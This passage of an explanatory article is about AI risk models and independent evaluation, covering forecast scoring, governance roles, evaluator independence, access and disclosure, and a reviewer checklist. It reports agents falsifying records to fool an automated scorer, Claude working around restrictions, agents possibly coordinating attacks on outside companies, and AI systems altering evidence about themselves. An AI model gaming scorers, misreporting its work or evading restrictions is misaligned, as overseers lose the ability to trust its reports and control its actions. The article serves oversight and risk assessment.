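The independence assumption can cause enormous errors. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a one-in-1,000 chance (again an invented figure) of attacking an outside company. A risk model that treats them as independent predicts about one attacker and puts the probability of 700 attackers at practically zero. That probability can be far too low if agents can share what they find, because one agent's success can then spread to hundreds of others.

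The falsified records make every later estimate less reliable, because developers use such records to measure how often agents misbehave. The falsifications the investigators saw were small and fairly obvious. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, but the same techniques could mislead a person reading the records. Cotra expects future groups of agents to be better at hiding their misbehaviour. If she is right, a period with no detected incidents will be weaker evidence of safety than it used to be.

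Anthropic's reviews of its own incidents check a different part of a risk model, the chance of noticing harm. Given the long delay in the January case, analysts shouldn't assume that staff will detect such incidents within days. The reviews also show that analysts can't count on a model to stop when it meets a restriction. Anthropic's October report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, found that Claude had worked around a restriction in most of the cases it covered.

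Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic each reported that they then slowed down reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for success, to improve safety. Anthropic also suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This closes one route by which agents could reach outsiders, but it does not make them less willing to cheat, and it makes the tests less like real use.

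Outsiders know less about whether the changes work. The investigation by Wijk and colleagues did not cover OpenAI's planned fixes, and they did not see the company's own 37-page report before it came out. After adding a safeguard, the developer still has to revise its risk model and estimate how often isolation will fail in future and how long a failure could go unnoticed.

None of the warnings described here can be scored, because "plausibly" is compatible with anything that happens next. Developers could fix this by publishing probabilities for less serious events that might come before a catastrophe, such as a test agent breaking into another organisation's systems within six months. A common way to score such a forecast is the Brier score:

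score = (p − o)²

Here *p* is the forecast probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A developer that gave the July event a 2% chance would have scored 0.96, and one that gave it 30% would have scored 0.49. A score from one event is weak evidence of how well a developer forecasts, but scores from fifty such forecasts would show whose probabilities deserve attention.

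### Who should build and review it

Developers know most about their AI systems, and some workshop participants thought developers should have to produce at least the basic risk models. Outside evaluators would then check, challenge and extend these models with independent information. This division seems sensible because developers have a commercial interest in low risk estimates. Jackson and colleagues also report a rule that an organisation should not provide services to a developer and later audit it.

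The EU Code divides the work inside the company into four responsibilities. Its suggested arrangement is roughly this:

| Responsibility | Who might hold it |
|---|---|
| Overseeing how the company manages the risks | A committee of the board |
| Managing the risks and responding to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products |
| Supporting and monitoring that work | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products |
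| Giving assurance that the process is adequate | Internal or external auditors |

The separation between the second and third rows matters most for a risk model. An executive who wants to launch a product shouldn't be the only person who decides whether an assumption still holds.

Independence from the company is harder to arrange. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators need expertise and independence, among other things, and should not own shares in the company they assess. METR comes fairly close to this. It relies on donations and has a policy of disclosing conflicts of interest that it can't remove. IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) adds that METR accepts no donations from AI companies or their employees, and that Anthropic doesn't pay METR for its work there.

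Refusing payment doesn't remove all pressure on an evaluator. METR used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI in the Hugging Face investigation. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. Their openness is helpful, but an evaluator that needs a company's permission to return will always have some reason to be tactful.

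Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture has a more obvious conflict of interest. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture to evaluate it, although Accenture is already the largest user of Anthropic's Claude Code. This goes against the workshop's rule. Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither exists yet. A regulator could reduce the problem by assigning evaluators at random, an idea on Jackson and colleagues' research agenda.

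### Access, redaction and disclosure

METR's work in 2026 shows how much the terms of a review can vary:

| Work | What METR could see | What the company controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face investigation, August | More than 1,000 transcripts, during six days at OpenAI | The scope and dates; redaction of non-public information |
| Review of Anthropic's misalignment assessment, October | Anthropic's internal Risk Report | Redaction and a veto, neither of which it used |
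| Assessment of research at Anthropic, November | Internal data and interviews with staff | Redaction of non-public information |
| Team based at Anthropic, from October | Internal tools, with access like that of the company's own risk team | Redaction in narrow categories agreed in advance; no veto |

Сизов reports that under the newest terms, METR may also state publicly whether it considers a redaction justified. This is an improvement. In the heavily redacted November assessment, METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least knew how much of the conclusion they had to take on trust.

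More access doesn't guarantee a better review. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) cites Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, who says evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what evaluators inside a company should see or how they should report it.

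Cotra thinks talk of "auditing" is premature because companies don't make standardised claims about loss of control that an auditor could confirm or refute. A risk model with a register of assumptions would partly meet her objection, since an auditor can check a statement such as "agents can't contact one another" even when nobody can verify the total risk.

Investigating an incident requires more access than reviewing a report. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to run the AI models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. This access would help them find out why agents misbehaved, which risk modellers need to know to predict whether the agents will do it again.

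Access to the full risk model should be restricted, because detailed scenarios could help attackers. The workshop participants favoured tiered disclosure, which gives different readers different levels of detail. In the hospital example, the public could see the structure, the range of the estimate and the main assumptions. Vetted researchers could also see the figures for each step, and only the authorities and a few evaluators would see exactly how an attack might work. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes a similar system with six levels, from public information to details that only the researchers directly involved may know.

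Developers may also keep quiet because they fear lawsuits. The workshop participants suggested legal protection for those who report a risk in good faith before they have a solution. They also pointed to NASA's reporting system for aviation, which gives companies a neutral place to share safety information they hesitate to give a regulator. The legal protection should cover only the report, because developers would have less reason to prevent incidents if it also excused the negligence behind them.

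The participants also considered an international body, similar to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, that would combine the findings of independent risk models. Jackson and colleagues warn that governments have pressured the climate panel and that it has tended to understate the pace of change. An AI panel would face similar pressure from governments and developers. If it published each risk model's result alongside the combined one, readers could at least see what the combined result left out.

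### A checklist for reviewers

- What decision is the risk model for, and is the evidence strong enough for that use?
- Which scenarios are missing, and could they push the total over the limit?
- Which inputs could reverse the decision, alone or together, and where did they come from?
- Does the ranking of safeguards stay the same with other experts and another structure?
- What did the analysts predict before each trial or backtest, and how far off were they?
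- Which important assumption has the weakest evidence, and who would notice if it failed?
- Has anything happened since the last update that should have triggered a new one?
- Could the AI system have altered or influenced the evidence about its own behaviour?
- Who paid the reviewers, what could they not see, and what could the company remove?
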